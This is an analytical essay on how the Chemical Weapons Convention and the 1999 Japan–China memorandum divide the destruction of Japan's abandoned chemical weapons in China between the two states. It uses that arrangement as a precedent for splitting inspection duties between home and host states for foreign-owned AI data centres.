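# Japan's abandoned chemical weapons in China as a precedent for dividing duties between home and host states

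## The weapons, the treaty and the question about foreign-owned data centres

The Imperial Japanese Army left poison-gas shells, canisters and drums in China at the end of the Second World War. Many still lie underground or under water, where they corrode and leak. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its *Position Paper on the Chemical Weapons Abandoned by Japan in China* (2023), put the casualties since the war at more than 2,000. The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention), a 1993 treaty in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction under inspection. Under its rule for weapons that one state left in another, Japan must supply everything needed to destroy them, and China must cooperate. The two governments have worked under this rule since the late 1990s and have missed every deadline so far.

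The rule divides one job between the state responsible for a dangerous thing and the state that controls the territory where it is located. An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could need a similar division. The data centres where companies train AI models are often in one country and owned by a firm from another, so inspectors checking what the computers were doing might need help from both governments. Could the Convention's division of duties work for such an agreement?

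### What Japan's army made, used and left behind

Japan came late to gas warfare. Its army finished building a factory on Ōkunoshima, a small island near Hiroshima, in 1929. *Ōkunoshima and Japan's Chemical Arsenal* (Doglia, 2018) puts the island's output from 1931 to 1945 at 6,616 tons of gas. These gases included mustard gas and lewisite, which blister the skin and lungs, as well as phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and several tear and vomiting agents. A plant at Sone, on Kyushu, loaded the gas into shells and bombs for shipment to the continent. By Doglia's count, the army made over two million munitions with a lethal filling and just under five million grenades with a non-lethal one. That agrees with the total of at least seven million munitions in *Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (Evans, 1997). Other powers made far more gas, but only Japan used its arsenal in the war.

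Japan used chemical weapons almost entirely against China, whose forces could not respond in kind. Japanese troops began using tear and vomiting agents widely in 1937, and they regularly fired lethal gas from December 1938 to July 1940. Deng and Evans (1997), in *Social and Environmental Aspects of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China*, count more than 375 chemical attacks in the campaign for Wuhan alone, between August and November 1938. In May 1942, in the Hebei village of Beitan, soldiers used choking gas on people hiding in underground passages and killed over 800 of them.

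Nobody has a firm total of chemical attacks or casualties for the war. Evans found accounts ranging from 889 attacks to 2,900. The Chinese government gave 1,241 documented uses in its 2023 position paper and 1,791 in a November 2025 white paper, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The 2025 figure covers only attacks with a confirmed date, place and casualty record. Both Chinese documents put casualties above 200,000, whereas Deng and Evans, drawing on Ji Xueren's history of the gas war, estimated 80,000 casualties and 10,000 deaths. The totals are uncertain partly because tear and vomiting agents leave little proof, as Doglia points out.

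In July 1944, after American threats to retaliate, the Japanese army's General Staff banned the use of chemical shells and pulled the stocks back from the front. Many were still in China a year later, when the Soviet Union attacked Japanese-held Manchuria. According to Deng and Evans, Tokyo feared that the Red Army would find the stockpiles and expose a breach of the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using gas in war, so the army hid them. On 12 August 1945, men of Unit 516, the army's chemical unit in Manchuria, threw drums of chemical agent off a railway bridge into the Nen River. Another unit buried over 200 drums in two large pits. When Chinese troops retook the occupied areas, they found no chemical weapons.

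Former soldiers of the units told both stories on a Japanese television programme in 1996. Historians depend on such memories because few documents survive. The military police had enforced secrecy at Ōkunoshima, which disappeared from Japanese maps in 1937, and Evans notes that the army's procedure before surrender included burning documents. China complained in its 2023 position paper that Japan had still not handed over full and accurate information about burial sites, so Chinese authorities learned of a site only when someone came across it.

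Researchers are still finding some records. In July 2026 a museum in Harbin published registration files on former members of Unit 516. The museum's researchers had obtained the files in Japan three years earlier. *New evidence details Japanese army's biochemical warfare* (Zhou, 2026) describes 148 pages of names, ranks, places of disarmament and similar details, which bring the unit's known personnel to 505. Files like these may lead researchers to families and diaries, but Zhou mentions no burial sites in them.

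Chinese officials also moved many of the weapons after the war. Between 1951 and 1963, a committee in Dunhua County, in the north-eastern province of Jilin, had two pits dug for munitions from other parts of the region. Deng and Evans describe about 3,000 people using 86 carts and sleds, drawn by horses and oxen, to bring shells from cities as far away as Shenyang, Harbin and Qiqihar. The first pit was 25 metres long and 10 metres deep. The pits are at Haerbaling, a hilly district about 50 kilometres from Dunhua town, and are the main reason most of the known weapons are in one remote place. Because so many shells were moved, their present position is often poor evidence of where Japanese soldiers left them.

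### How many weapons remained

China gave its figure in February 1992, while states were negotiating the Convention at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. In the Conference's *Final Record of the 614th Plenary Meeting* (1992), the Chinese delegate, Hu Xiaodi, said that people in China had so far found about 2.3 million abandoned chemical munitions. Hu said China had destroyed or partly treated roughly 300,000, which left about 2 million. Most of these were still in the ground, Hu added, and nobody could verify the number before excavation. China probably counted munitions still buried in the Dunhua pits as found, since it placed 1.8 million of the 2 million in Jilin province, where the pits are.

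Japan's first figure followed in May 1996, when Shigekazu Sato of the Japanese Foreign Ministry announced an estimate of 700,000 for Jilin. It was based on very little digging. Evans reports that a survey team counted 450 munitions in one cubic metre of a pit at Dunhua and 465 in one cubic metre of another, and scaled up from there. Each munition counted therefore stood for about 765 in the published total, which would be badly wrong if the shells lay less densely a few metres away. People often compare Japan's 700,000 with China's 2 million, although China's number covers the whole country and not just Jilin. For Jilin alone, the dispute was between 700,000 and 1.8 million.

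The Japanese estimate then fell. In June 2004 China Daily (2004) reported that Japan expected about 670,000 weapons at Haerbaling, or 90 per cent of the weapons its army had abandoned in China. Less than two years later, when the two countries were about to ask for their first extension, China Daily (2006) reported that Japanese government sources put the number there at 300,000 to 400,000. That range became the official declared figure, and most later accounts repeat it.

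Even this is probably too high. In *ハルバ嶺事業* ("The Haerbaling Project"), Japan's Cabinet Office gives the declared range alongside its own estimate of 100,000 to 200,000 munitions, based on years of excavation. This estimate deserves more weight than the earlier ones because it comes from emptying the pits rather than sampling them. Crews had removed just over 100,000 munitions by March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office. But the estimate is Japan's alone, and it covers only one site. China has found abandoned weapons at more than 120 sites in 18 provinces, regions and cities, and there is still no reliable total for the whole country.

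The number of munitions matters a great deal to the state that has to pay for destroying them. Evans calculated in 1997 that destroying 2 million munitions in the ten years the Convention allowed would mean destroying about 909 every working day, at 220 working days a year. With Japan's figure for Jilin, the pace would have been about a third of that. For comparison, Evans cited a German plant that had recovered 10,559 old chemical munitions in 17 years and had not yet destroyed them all.

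### The Convention and its two roles

At the meeting in February 1992, China and Japan disagreed about who should destroy abandoned chemical weapons, as well as about numbers. Hu wanted the Convention to require a state that had used and abandoned chemical weapons to destroy them. Japan's delegate, Donowaki, replied the same day, and the Conference on Disarmament's record of his reply describes a problem much like the one with foreign-owned data centres. He argued that every state is sovereign on its own territory, so weapons found there should normally be that state's concern first. An abandoning state "will not normally have jurisdiction or the sovereign right to enter" the other country. It might also be impossible to identify, or might never join the treaty. If the whole duty fell on such a state, the weapons might never be destroyed.

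Japan had an obvious interest in this argument because it stood to pay the most, but the point about entry is sound. China's argument was also sound. China had neither made the weapons nor agreed to receive them, and it saw no reason to bear the burden of removing them.

Japan's Cabinet Office reproduces the Convention's clauses on each state's duties in *Abandoned Chemical Weapons (ACW) projects in China*. Abandoned chemical weapons are those that a state left on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without that state's consent. The state that left them (the Abandoning State Party) must provide "all necessary financial, technical, expert, facility as well as other resources". The state where they lie (the Territorial State Party) must provide "appropriate cooperation". The Convention does not define that phrase, so Japan and China had to negotiate much of its meaning.

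None of this could bind Japan until someone showed that the weapons were Japanese. Japan at first said it lacked the evidence to accept responsibility, but joint surveys with China, which began in 1991, changed its position. According to one report that Evans cites, surveyors at Haerbaling in 1995 confirmed that 356 of 366 excavated munitions were Japanese. Japan now accepts that most of the weapons belonged to its former army.

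The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague, oversees the work. It carries out the Convention on behalf of its members, which numbered 193 in July 2025 according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. All members meet once a year in a general conference, but two smaller organs matter more for the weapons in China. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, approves the schedule for destroying the weapons and any change to it. The Technical Secretariat is the OPCW's staff and includes its inspectors. It had about 520 officials in the late 2000s, some 280 of whom worked on verification and inspection, according to *Biological and Chemical Weapons*, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Japan and China bring their joint plan to the Council, and inspectors from outside both countries check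 what they declare.

### Data centres that belong to foreign firms

An AI model acquires its abilities in training, a computation in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers to fit a very large body of data. The largest training runs can occupy a data centre for weeks or months. Compute is the usual word for the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. If governments agreed to limit, or just monitor, the largest training runs, someone would have to find out what the chips in particular buildings were doing, which would require access to the buildings, the machines, and the company's records and engineers.

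Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia. The chips inside are foreign-owned compute, which means they are in one state but owned or run by a firm from another. The United States is the home state, where the firm is based, and Malaysia is the host state, where the chips are.

The United States can order the company's executives to disclose what they are training or to stop a run, as far as US law allows. Malaysia decides whether foreign inspectors may enter the country, and its police and officials can enter the building. If the agreement puts the whole duty on the United States, inspection still depends on Malaysia, because neither American officials nor international inspectors may enter a building there without its consent. Donowaki raised the same objection about chemical shells in 1992. If the agreement puts the whole duty on Malaysia, its officials can enter the hall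 and count the servers, but they may still be unable to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary business, because a head office in America controls the software, the logs and the staff who understand them. Either government could therefore truthfully say that part of the job is something only the other can do.

The Convention is worth examining because its members have already divided duties in this way in a binding treaty. The state that abandoned the weapons must provide the money and technical expertise, the state where they lie must give access, and an international inspectorate monitors both. China and Japan have applied these rules for nearly thirty years, despite a bitter history and many reasons to distrust each other. The failures in that period may be as useful as the rules themselves to anyone drafting an AI agreement, since they show where divided duties can fail.

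The comparison has limits. China never consented to the shells, while Malaysia would have approved the data centre and would probably want to keep it. A shell is waste, and the duty ends once a crew has destroyed it, whereas a data centre is a working business that would need monitoring for as long as it runs. The Convention also covers working chemical plants, many of them foreign-owned, and its drafters put the duty for those on the host state instead.

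## What the Chemical Weapons Convention asks of each state

The Chemical Weapons Convention's main duty for weapons left abroad is in Article I(3), under which each member state undertakes to destroy all chemical weapons it abandoned on the territory of another member state. Part IV(B) of the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, or Verification Annex, sets out the procedures for the two states, from their first declarations to a joint plan for destruction.

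### Two duties to destroy the same shells

Article I(2) creates a second duty that overlaps with the first. Each member must destroy the chemical weapons it owns or possesses and those in places under its jurisdiction or control. A Japanese shell in Jilin is under Chinese jurisdiction, so on a plain reading both governments must destroy it. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* supports that reading. In the U.S. view, each state's duty is separate and complete, and neither state can use the other's refusal to act as an excuse.

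The wording about places arose from a problem similar to that of foreign-owned data centres. According to the U.S. government, the negotiators could not agree whether a member state that owns part of a company "controls" a chemical agent the company develops in another member state, so they applied jurisdiction and control to places instead of things, because the law on places was clearer. A government is therefore responsible for what is on its territory, whoever owns it, and for anything the state itself owns or possesses elsewhere.

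The special rules for abandoned weapons apply only if the weapons arrived or stayed "without the consent" of the territorial state (Article II(6)). If a government had agreed to let an ally store mustard gas shells on its soil, those shells would not be abandoned weapons, and the ordinary rules would apply. Under Article IV(11), the host would have to make every effort to get the shells removed within a year of joining the Convention. If they stayed, the host would have to destroy them, and the owner would share that duty if it was also a member. Each state pays for what it must destroy under Article IV(16), but the ordinary rules do not oblige the owner to supply all the money, experts and equipment.

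A state accused of abandoning weapons could therefore save a great deal by showing consent. A state could hardly claim consent for shells that its defeated army hid in a country it had invaded. Consent is much less clear where weapons arrived by agreement and stayed after the agreement ended. Article II(6) has no test of consent and no rule about who must prove it.

The other condition is the cut-off date of 1 January 1925. States signed the Geneva Protocol that year, and the U.S. government says the date also roughly marks the end of production of First World War weapons. A European country that digs up shells from that war has to deal with them itself. The cut-off did not exempt Japan, whose factory opened in 1929.

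### From declarations to an agreed plan

The territorial state and the abandoning state must each declare the weapons. Under paragraphs 8 and 10 of Part IV(B), each must send the Technical Secretariat all available information on the weapons' location, type, quantity and condition, and on how they came to be abandoned, within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for that state. If the territorial state finds more weapons later, it has 180 days from the discovery to declare them under paragraph 9. The OPCW's handbook for declarations, *Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (2008), applies the 180-day limit to the abandoning state too, if it discovers weapons, or information about them, in another country. The handbook has a different set of forms for each state, with a separate form to be completed for every location.

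Declarations from both states are useful because each state knows different things. Evans reproduces lists that a group of experts drew up in 1993, while states were preparing for the Convention. The abandoning state's list covers the date and manner of abandonment, the year of production, identification marks and the purity of the agent, which an army's archives would contain. The territorial state's list covers the date of discovery, the weapons' current condition and how easy they are to reach. Inspectors can compare the two declarations. But each state has to provide details only "to the extent possible", so a country whose army burned its records can submit a declaration with few details without breaking the rule.

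Articles III(2) and IV(17) let a member exempt from these rules any weapons that were buried on its territory before 1977 and remain buried. This could have excluded the largest deposits, the pits at Haerbaling, which date from before 1977. According to the U.S. government, the exemption was meant to spare states a dangerous and expensive job where the weapons posed little risk to the purpose of the Convention. The choice seems to belong to the state where the weapons are buried. If so, China could insist on digging up the shells, and Japan could not use the exemption to refuse.

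After both states submit their declarations, inspectors check them under paragraph 11 and decide whether a site needs systematic verification, which means regular visits and on-site instruments to detect any removal of weapons. According to Evans, the OPCW expected in 1997 that about 40 sites worldwide would be declared for old and abandoned weapons. It planned to visit 12 a year, with an average of six inspectors staying for three days. At that rate, inspectors would visit each site about once every three years.

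Paragraph 11 also deals with one of Donowaki's objections, that it may be hard to tell who left the weapons. If necessary, the Secretariat must verify their origin and establish evidence of who abandoned them. It sends its report to the Executive Council, the territorial state and the state named as responsible. Either government may contest the report through the Convention's dispute procedures or before the Council.

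Under the U.S. government's interpretation, a state becomes an abandoning state when it declares itself one, accepts identification by others, or loses a dispute over the matter. Until then, the territorial state has no abandoning state to turn to. Paragraph 12 provides for settling disputes "expeditiously" but sets no time limit, so a government that kept denying the facts could delay the work for years. China avoided such a dispute because Japan accepted that most of the weapons were its own.

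The territorial state may then request consultations. They must begin within 30 days after the Secretariat hears of the request, and the two governments must send the Secretariat an agreed plan within 180 days of the same date. Talks that start on the last permitted day leave 150 days to settle the technology, site and timetable for a programme of a kind neither country has run before. The Council can allow more time if both states ask. It cannot write a plan for them under these paragraphs, so either government can block a plan by refusing to agree. Paragraph 18 lets the two states make further agreements, and Japan and China did so in a 1999 memorandum.

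If nobody can identify the abandoning state, or if it has not joined the Convention, paragraph 16 allows the territorial state to ask the OPCW and other members for help, which they do not have to give. In the U.S. government's view, Article I(2) still requires the territorial state to destroy the weapons. A member that left weapons in a country outside the Convention must declare them but need not destroy them, which gave countries with abandoned foreign weapons on their territory a good reason to join. With nearly every country now a member, both cases should be rare. They would be much more common under an AI agreement that began with a handful of members.

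### Who supplies what, and who pays the inspectors

Paragraph 15 requires Japan to supply the resources and China to cooperate. The U.S. government concludes that, in effect, the abandoning state carries out the destruction.

Destruction takes considerable resources because the Convention rules out the cheap methods. Japan's Cabinet Office lists, among the provisions governing its work, a ban on dumping the weapons in water, burying them or burning them in open pits. Destruction must convert the chemicals irreversibly, at facilities designed for the purpose. An abandoning state therefore has to build an industrial plant in another country, and it can hardly do that without land, permits and usable roads, which only the territorial state can provide.

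The Convention is less clear about who pays for verification. For ordinary chemical weapons, Article IV(16) requires the state that must destroy them to pay also for inspections of their storage and destruction, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. Paragraph 17 of Part IV(B) extends Article IV to abandoned weapons. Since the abandoning state must provide all the necessary money, Japan most likely has to pay for verification.

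When the Convention took effect, it was unclear who would pay to verify the destruction of abandoned chemical weapons. Evans found that some people took "destruction" to include verification and others did not, and listed China, Japan and the OPCW as possible payers. It was also unclear who would pay for the inspectors' travel. For ordinary chemical weapons, the OPCW paid for the journey from The Hague to the point of entry, and the host state paid from there. Evans thought that Japan might have to pay for the second part of the journey for weapons identified as Japanese, and China for weapons that nobody could identify. Verification probably costs little compared with destruction. Evans cites an estimate for Russia's 40,000-ton stockpile that put verification at nine per cent of the cost of destruction, including checks on production plants that Japan's programme would not need.

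The table gives the main duties and rights of each state.

| Matter | Abandoning state (Japan) | Territorial state (China) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First declaration | Within 30 days of joining, report what it left and where | Within 30 days of joining, report what is on its soil |
| Later discoveries | Report within 180 days, according to the OPCW's handbook | Report within 180 days |
| Finding on who left the weapons | May contest it | May name a state, and may contest the finding |
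| Consultations | Must begin within 30 days after the Secretariat hears of the request | May request them, and must tell the Secretariat at once |
| Destruction plan | Must agree it with the territorial state within 180 days | Must agree it with the abandoning state within 180 days |
| Destruction | Must provide all necessary money, technology, experts, facilities and other resources | Must provide appropriate cooperation |
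| Cost of verification | Probably pays | Probably pays only if no abandoning state is available |
| Request to change the terms | Only together with the territorial state | Alone or together with the abandoning state |
| Abandoning state unknown or not a member | No duty under the Convention | Must destroy the weapons, and may ask the OPCW and other members for help |

### The deadline and who can change it

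Article IV(6) requires destruction to start within two years after the Convention takes effect for a member and to finish within ten years of the Convention's own entry into force. The ten-year deadline was 29 April 2007 for every state that had joined by then. It applied to weapons filled with chemicals on Schedule 1, the Convention's list of the agents most closely tied to weapons, which includes mustard gas and lewisite. The limit was five years for other fillings and for empty munitions.

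In February 1992, before any state had signed the Convention, the Russian foreign minister told the Conference on Disarmament that Russia could not guarantee to meet the ten-year limit. The chairman of the negotiating committee described the response that June in the Conference's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). The draft kept the limit but allowed a slower start and made an extension "unlikely but not entirely impossible". A state would have to apply within nine years of entry into force. The full conference of members would decide after a recommendation from the Executive Council, and a state granted an extension would report every three months instead of once a year. The final text, as quoted by Japan's Cabinet Office, allows no extension beyond 29 April 2012, 15 years after entry into force.

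Most of the shells in China come under a looser rule because they are old as well as abandoned. Article II(5) defines old chemical weapons as those made before 1925, and those made between 1925 and 1946 that have deteriorated so much that they can no longer be used. For abandoned weapons in the second group, paragraph 17 of Part IV(B) lets the Executive Council modify the provisions on destruction, or in exceptional cases suspend them, if this poses no risk to the Convention's object and purpose. The Council can change more than dates under this paragraph, which does not mention the 15-year limit. This probably explains how the programme in China could lawfully continue past both 2007 and 2012. If an abandoned weapon is still usable or was made after 1946, the Council can change only the time limit and the order of destruction, and only in exceptional circumstances.

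Much therefore depends on whether a rusty shell is "usable". The Convention does not define the word, and experts were still arguing about it in 1997. Evans expected a shell to count as usable if parts of it could be reused in a modern weapon, and pointed out that usable shells would cost more to destroy because the work would have to be done quickly. The OPCW's 2008 handbook leaves the question to case-by-case assessment, with both states submitting whatever information they think relevant.

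Under paragraph 17, a request for these changes must come from the territorial state, alone or jointly with the abandoning state, and must include specific proposals and detailed reasons. Japan therefore needs China's agreement each time it wants more time from the Council. This gives China leverage when Japan is late, but it also requires China to endorse every extension formally.

### How the negotiators reached the compromise

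On 20 February 1992, a week before Hu and Donowaki spoke, China set out terms that went well beyond what the Convention now requires, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Proposals on the Issue of Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (1992). The abandoning state would have been responsible for undoing the consequences of using chemical weapons and for destroying those it left. It would have had five years to destroy weapons discovered before the Convention took effect, and two years from discovery for any found later. China argued that putting the burden on the victim would encourage states to use chemical weapons abroad and leave them there.

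Japan wanted nearly the reverse. In a reply recorded by the Conference on Disarmament, Donowaki suggested providing for cases where the country that found the weapons wanted the abandoning country to cooperate, so that the territorial state would lead and the abandoning state would help. He warned that making states responsible retroactively, "for who knows how many years", would cause confusion, and said Japan might accept a cut-off date. He also thought the Conference was the wrong place for a dispute between two countries, although Hu had just argued that the question concerned the rights and duties of every future member.

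China then looked for allies. On 4 June, China, Algeria, Egypt, India, Iran, Kenya, Mexico, Myanmar, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Zaire proposed amendments to the chairman's draft, in the UN's *Working paper on abandoned chemical weapons* (1992). By 26 June the chairman had a solution, but governments still had to approve it. The Conference on Disarmament sent the finished draft to the UN General Assembly in its report of 3 September.

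China did well on the main point. Article I(3) is nearly word for word the first half of the sentence it had proposed, and paragraph 15 assigns the costs to the abandoning state. China did not get the short deadlines it wanted or the duty to undo the consequences. It had also wanted to oblige the OPCW to help a state that found weapons of unknown origin, but paragraph 16 only lets such a state ask for help. Japan got a cut-off date, though one too early to help it, and a procedure that depends on agreement between the two governments.

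The drafts also bear on whether China must destroy the shells itself if Japan refuses to. The U.S. government thinks it must. China's draft indirectly supports this reading, because it would have made an express exception to the general duty for weapons that another state had abandoned, and the final Article I(2) has no such exception. But the note by the Conference on Disarmament's chairman supports the opposite reading. Article I(2) requires a state to destroy "chemical weapons", while Article I(3) requires it to destroy "all chemical weapons" it abandoned. According to the chairman, this difference in wording was a precondition of the compromise on responsibility. Leaving out "all" from Article I(2) probably allowed China to maintain that its own duty did not extend to Japanese shells. Evans, summarising the duties in 1997, listed destruction as the territorial state's job only where the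 abandoning state was unknown or outside the Convention.

The American reading seems to fit the text better, but the negotiators appear to have reached agreement partly by leaving the question open. This has mattered little in China because Japan accepts its duty, though it would matter a great deal if an abandoning state refused to do so.

### What the text leaves open

The largest gap is the phrase "appropriate cooperation" in paragraph 15. Evans thought it could mean sharing the costs, lending staff or equipment, allowing free use of infrastructure, or none of these. Part II of the Convention's Verification Annex is more exact about inspections of one member's facilities, such as a military base, on another member's soil. The host must facilitate the inspection and give inspectors the support they need to work "in a timely and effective manner", so a host that delayed would be in breach.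 Paragraph 15 does not mention time, and anyone drafting an AI agreement would do better to copy the Part II rule.

Safety standards are another uncertainty. Article IV(10) requires each member to follow "its national standards for safety and emissions" when it destroys chemical weapons. This is clear when a state destroys weapons on its own territory, but when Japan destroys shells in China, the phrase could refer to either country's standards.

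Part IV(B) does not mention people injured by the weapons. Some of them had already made claims against Japan. Deng and Evans report that ten Chinese citizens demanded 20 million yen from the Japanese government in August 1996, and that 14 injured people and bereaved relatives sued in Tokyo that December. Japan maintained that the 1972 joint communiqué, which normalised relations with China, had settled all claims arising from the war.

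The text does not clearly cover polluted soil either. The definition of destruction requires a crew only to convert the agent and wreck the shell, so arsenic from lewisite can remain in the ground. According to Deng and Evans, the authorities in Dunhua closed the area around the weapons to farming, grazing and mushroom picking in 1963, and it was still unusable in 1997. The two governments disagreed about how bad the damage was. After a joint survey found raised levels of chloride in the soil, a possible sign of leaking shells, the head of the Japanese team made a preliminary assessment that there was no environmental hazard. A Chinese delegate called the sampling results "unrealistic".

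Part IV(B) has no penalty for finishing late. Article XII allows sanctions against members that break the rules, but a state working to an extended deadline approved by the Council is not obviously breaking them. Other members can still apply political pressure. At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2025, more than a dozen countries, including Russia, South Africa and Tunisia, backed China in calling on Japan to speed up, according to the news report *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons*. Uganda's representative, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, asked for stronger OPCW supervision of the work.

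## The 1999 memorandum and how Japan and China divide the work

On 30 July 1999, Japan's ambassador, Sakutaro Tanino, and China's assistant foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed a memorandum in Beijing that settled much of what "appropriate cooperation" means. Japan's Cabinet Office says in *Development of the ACW projects* that China first asked Japan to deal with the weapons in 1990. According to Evans, the two countries had rarely discussed the subject before, and began talks in 1991 because they realized that the Convention would make the abandoning state responsible.

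### What the memorandum settles

The Japanese government summarised the memorandum in eight points, available in the Federation of American Scientists' *Signing of the Memorandum of Understanding between Japan and China* (1999). Japan acknowledged that a huge quantity of its former army's chemical weapons was in China. It accepted the duties of an abandoning state for the weapons that joint surveys had confirmed as Japanese, and for any that later surveys would confirm. The two governments therefore only have to agree on what each newly found shell is, without reopening the question of who is responsible.

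Japan also promised to obey Chinese law and to give the highest priority to preventing pollution and protecting workers. On these conditions, China consented to having the weapons destroyed on its territory, so it could presumably withdraw its consent if Japan broke its promises.

Under the memorandum, China's environmental standards apply in principle, and the two governments assess and monitor the effects of the work. Experts from the two countries were still discussing the actual limits in April 2003, according to a Japanese government paper for a conference reviewing the Convention.

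Neither government can choose the technology alone. The memorandum calls for a mature method that is reliable in efficiency, safety and environmental effect, and experts from both sides must examine the options before the final decision. Japan had started looking by itself. In May 1998 it created a group of experts to study possible methods, and it then published a call for proposals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Technology Study Group for the Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons*. The experts from the two sides did not agree on a technology until about April 2003, nearly four years after the memorandum. By then the governments had also agreed in principle to put the main plant near Haerbaling.

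The two governments handle disagreements themselves, and the Japanese summary mentions no arbitrator or court. If an accident happens during destruction, they must consult at once. Japan must then arrange compensation on terms that satisfy both sides, with China's cooperation. This clause covers only the destruction work, so it would not help a farmer who digs up a forgotten shell. If the governments cannot agree on a site or a method, the work has to wait. That delay is tolerable for shells that have been in the ground for decades, though dangerous for people living nearby. A similar delay would be a serious defect in an AI agreement, because a company could finish a training run while the governments were still talking.

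In April 2012 Japan and China signed a second memorandum to cover work after 29 April, the latest deadline the Convention allows for destroying ordinary chemical weapons. Japan's Cabinet Office (2023) still lists the 1999 memorandum, alongside the Convention, as a legal basis for the programme's budget.

### Why the destruction takes place in China

The Convention obliges Japan to destroy the shells but does not specify where. Shen (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, told the Executive Council that China had made a great concession by agreeing to Japan's request to destroy them on Chinese soil. The Japanese summary of the memorandum records China's consent but not who asked for it. China's description seems fair in one respect, since the arrangement leaves the plants, the toxic waste and the risk of accidents in the country that the shells already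 endanger.

The condition of the shells probably explains the request. The 2003 Japanese paper describes munitions so corroded or bent that crews cannot easily take them apart, with different types and calibres mixed together. Some contain picric acid, an explosive that may have formed easily detonated salts. Shipping many of these shells by sea would have endangered the crews and the ports at both ends.

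China also gained a good deal of control. Japanese specialists work under Chinese law and need Chinese permission to enter the country. If Japan had taken the shells home, China would have been rid of them sooner, but it would have had to rely on Japan and the OPCW to report what happened to them.

### One shell, from discovery to destruction

If a building crew in Jiamusi, a city in north-eastern China, digs up a corroded shell, Chinese officials have to secure it and tell Japan. China acts alone at this point and probably bears the cost, because Japan has not yet accepted the shell as its own.

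Better records would make such surprises rarer. In *Japan's Efforts and Progress on the Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons*, a paper for the 2023 review conference, Japan maintains that it has given China all the information it has on the weapons' location. In 1993 it handed over material on wartime production and troop deployments, and in 2005 it handed over material on arsenals and depots. Six interviews with former soldiers followed in 2006 and 2007. China still considers the information incomplete. Under the current destruction plan, which the Executive Council approved in October 2022, Japan must keep looking for information and pass on what it finds.

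Japanese and Chinese specialists next examine the shell to establish whether it is chemical and whether it is Japanese. Japan pays for this stage. It had carried out 23 field surveys in China by April 2003. Either government can delay the investigation and everything that follows, because China controls access to the site and Japan's duties begin only once both sides confirm the shell's origin. The 2022 plan, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons*, gave Japan until the end of 2023 to investigate suspected weapons that China had already reported at three places and in storehouses around the country.

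If more shells are likely to be buried at a site, a team excavates it. The first excavation took place in Beian, in Heilongjiang province, in September 2000. Japan is responsible for the digging and pays for it, while China assists and supervises. In its official report for 2015, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)* ("Report on China's Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention"), China stated that it had "supervised and assisted" Japan in 13 projects that year to excavate, recover and verify suspected weapons. China has acquired the supervisory role in practice, helped by Japan's promise to obey Chinese law, although supervision is not an obvious part of "appropriate cooperation". China can also stop a dig by closing the site.

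After workers have identified and packed the shell, it goes to a storehouse. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023) that China was storing 32,300 weapons at Japan's request in early 2023. China therefore has custody of the shell, but Japan still has to destroy it and pay the costs. Moving it requires China's cooperation, and the two governments have agreed to consolidate the storehouses and bring them up to a common standard.

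Both states declare each confirmed shell to the OPCW. Under the 2022 plan, Japan declares whatever the investigations identify as abandoned chemical weapons. China made its first declaration in May 1997 and had made 59 by April 2023. Because each state reports separately, neither can keep a confirmed shell out of the OPCW's records by not declaring it.

Finally, a truck takes the shell to the large plant at Haerbaling or to a mobile plant nearer the storehouse. Japan provides the plant and runs the destruction. Japan could halt the work by withholding money or staff, and China could halt it by withdrawing consent or refusing entry. Japan relies heavily on China at this stage. During the pandemic, for example, China had to arrange border entry, transfers, site access and return travel for Japanese staff, as well as transport for their equipment.

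### The offices and the inspectors

On 19 March 1999, a few months before the memorandum, Japan's Cabinet decided to create an office for the programme. The Abandoned Chemical Weapons Office opened on 1 April in the Prime Minister's Office, now the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office describes the new office's purpose as fulfilling Japan's duty under the Convention and contributing to relations with China.

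Its counterpart is an office in China's Foreign Ministry that deals only with the Japanese weapons. The Chinese military is also involved. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) reported that an arms-control official from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, joined an OPCW event on the programme in September 2022. A separate office in the industry ministry handles inspections of China's chemical industry.

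Japanese and Chinese officials have met in a joint working group since 1997. An expert group under it began work in 1999 and was meeting monthly in 2003 to discuss technical and practical questions. In December 2005, the governments reached a rough agreement on a joint organisation to oversee the planned plant in Jilin, according to China Daily's *Japan, China to jointly destroy WWII weapons* (2005). China, Japan and the Technical Secretariat held 37 rounds of three-way talks between 2005 and April 2023, where they discussed progress and arranged verification.

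By April 2003, inspectors had made eight initial inspections of storehouses, where the declared shells were already in sealed packaging. The Secretariat asked to see shells before crews packed them, so Japan and China allowed three more inspections during excavation, before any declaration. This concession was useful because inspectors who see only sealed packages have to trust the labels. Japan still wanted lighter verification in general. It argued in the same 2003 paper that nobody was likely to use such damaged shells as weapons, and that the OPCW could streamline its checks without making the work less transparent.

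Inspections have since become frequent. China had received 146 inspections of the Japanese weapons by April 2023. Inspectors made another 14 visits to abandoned-weapons facilities in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). That is more than the 12 a year the OPCW once expected to make worldwide.

When the pandemic stopped travel, the three parties tried a new method, and in October 2022 inspectors checked the Haerbaling site online. Japan's government called the inspection a success, and China has presented it as a way to keep up the work during the pandemic. Neither government's account gives a reason to think it was as good as a visit. Inspectors on a video link depend on the people at the other end to show them the right things. Inspectors returned in person in April 2023, starting with storehouses in Jiujiang and Wuhan.

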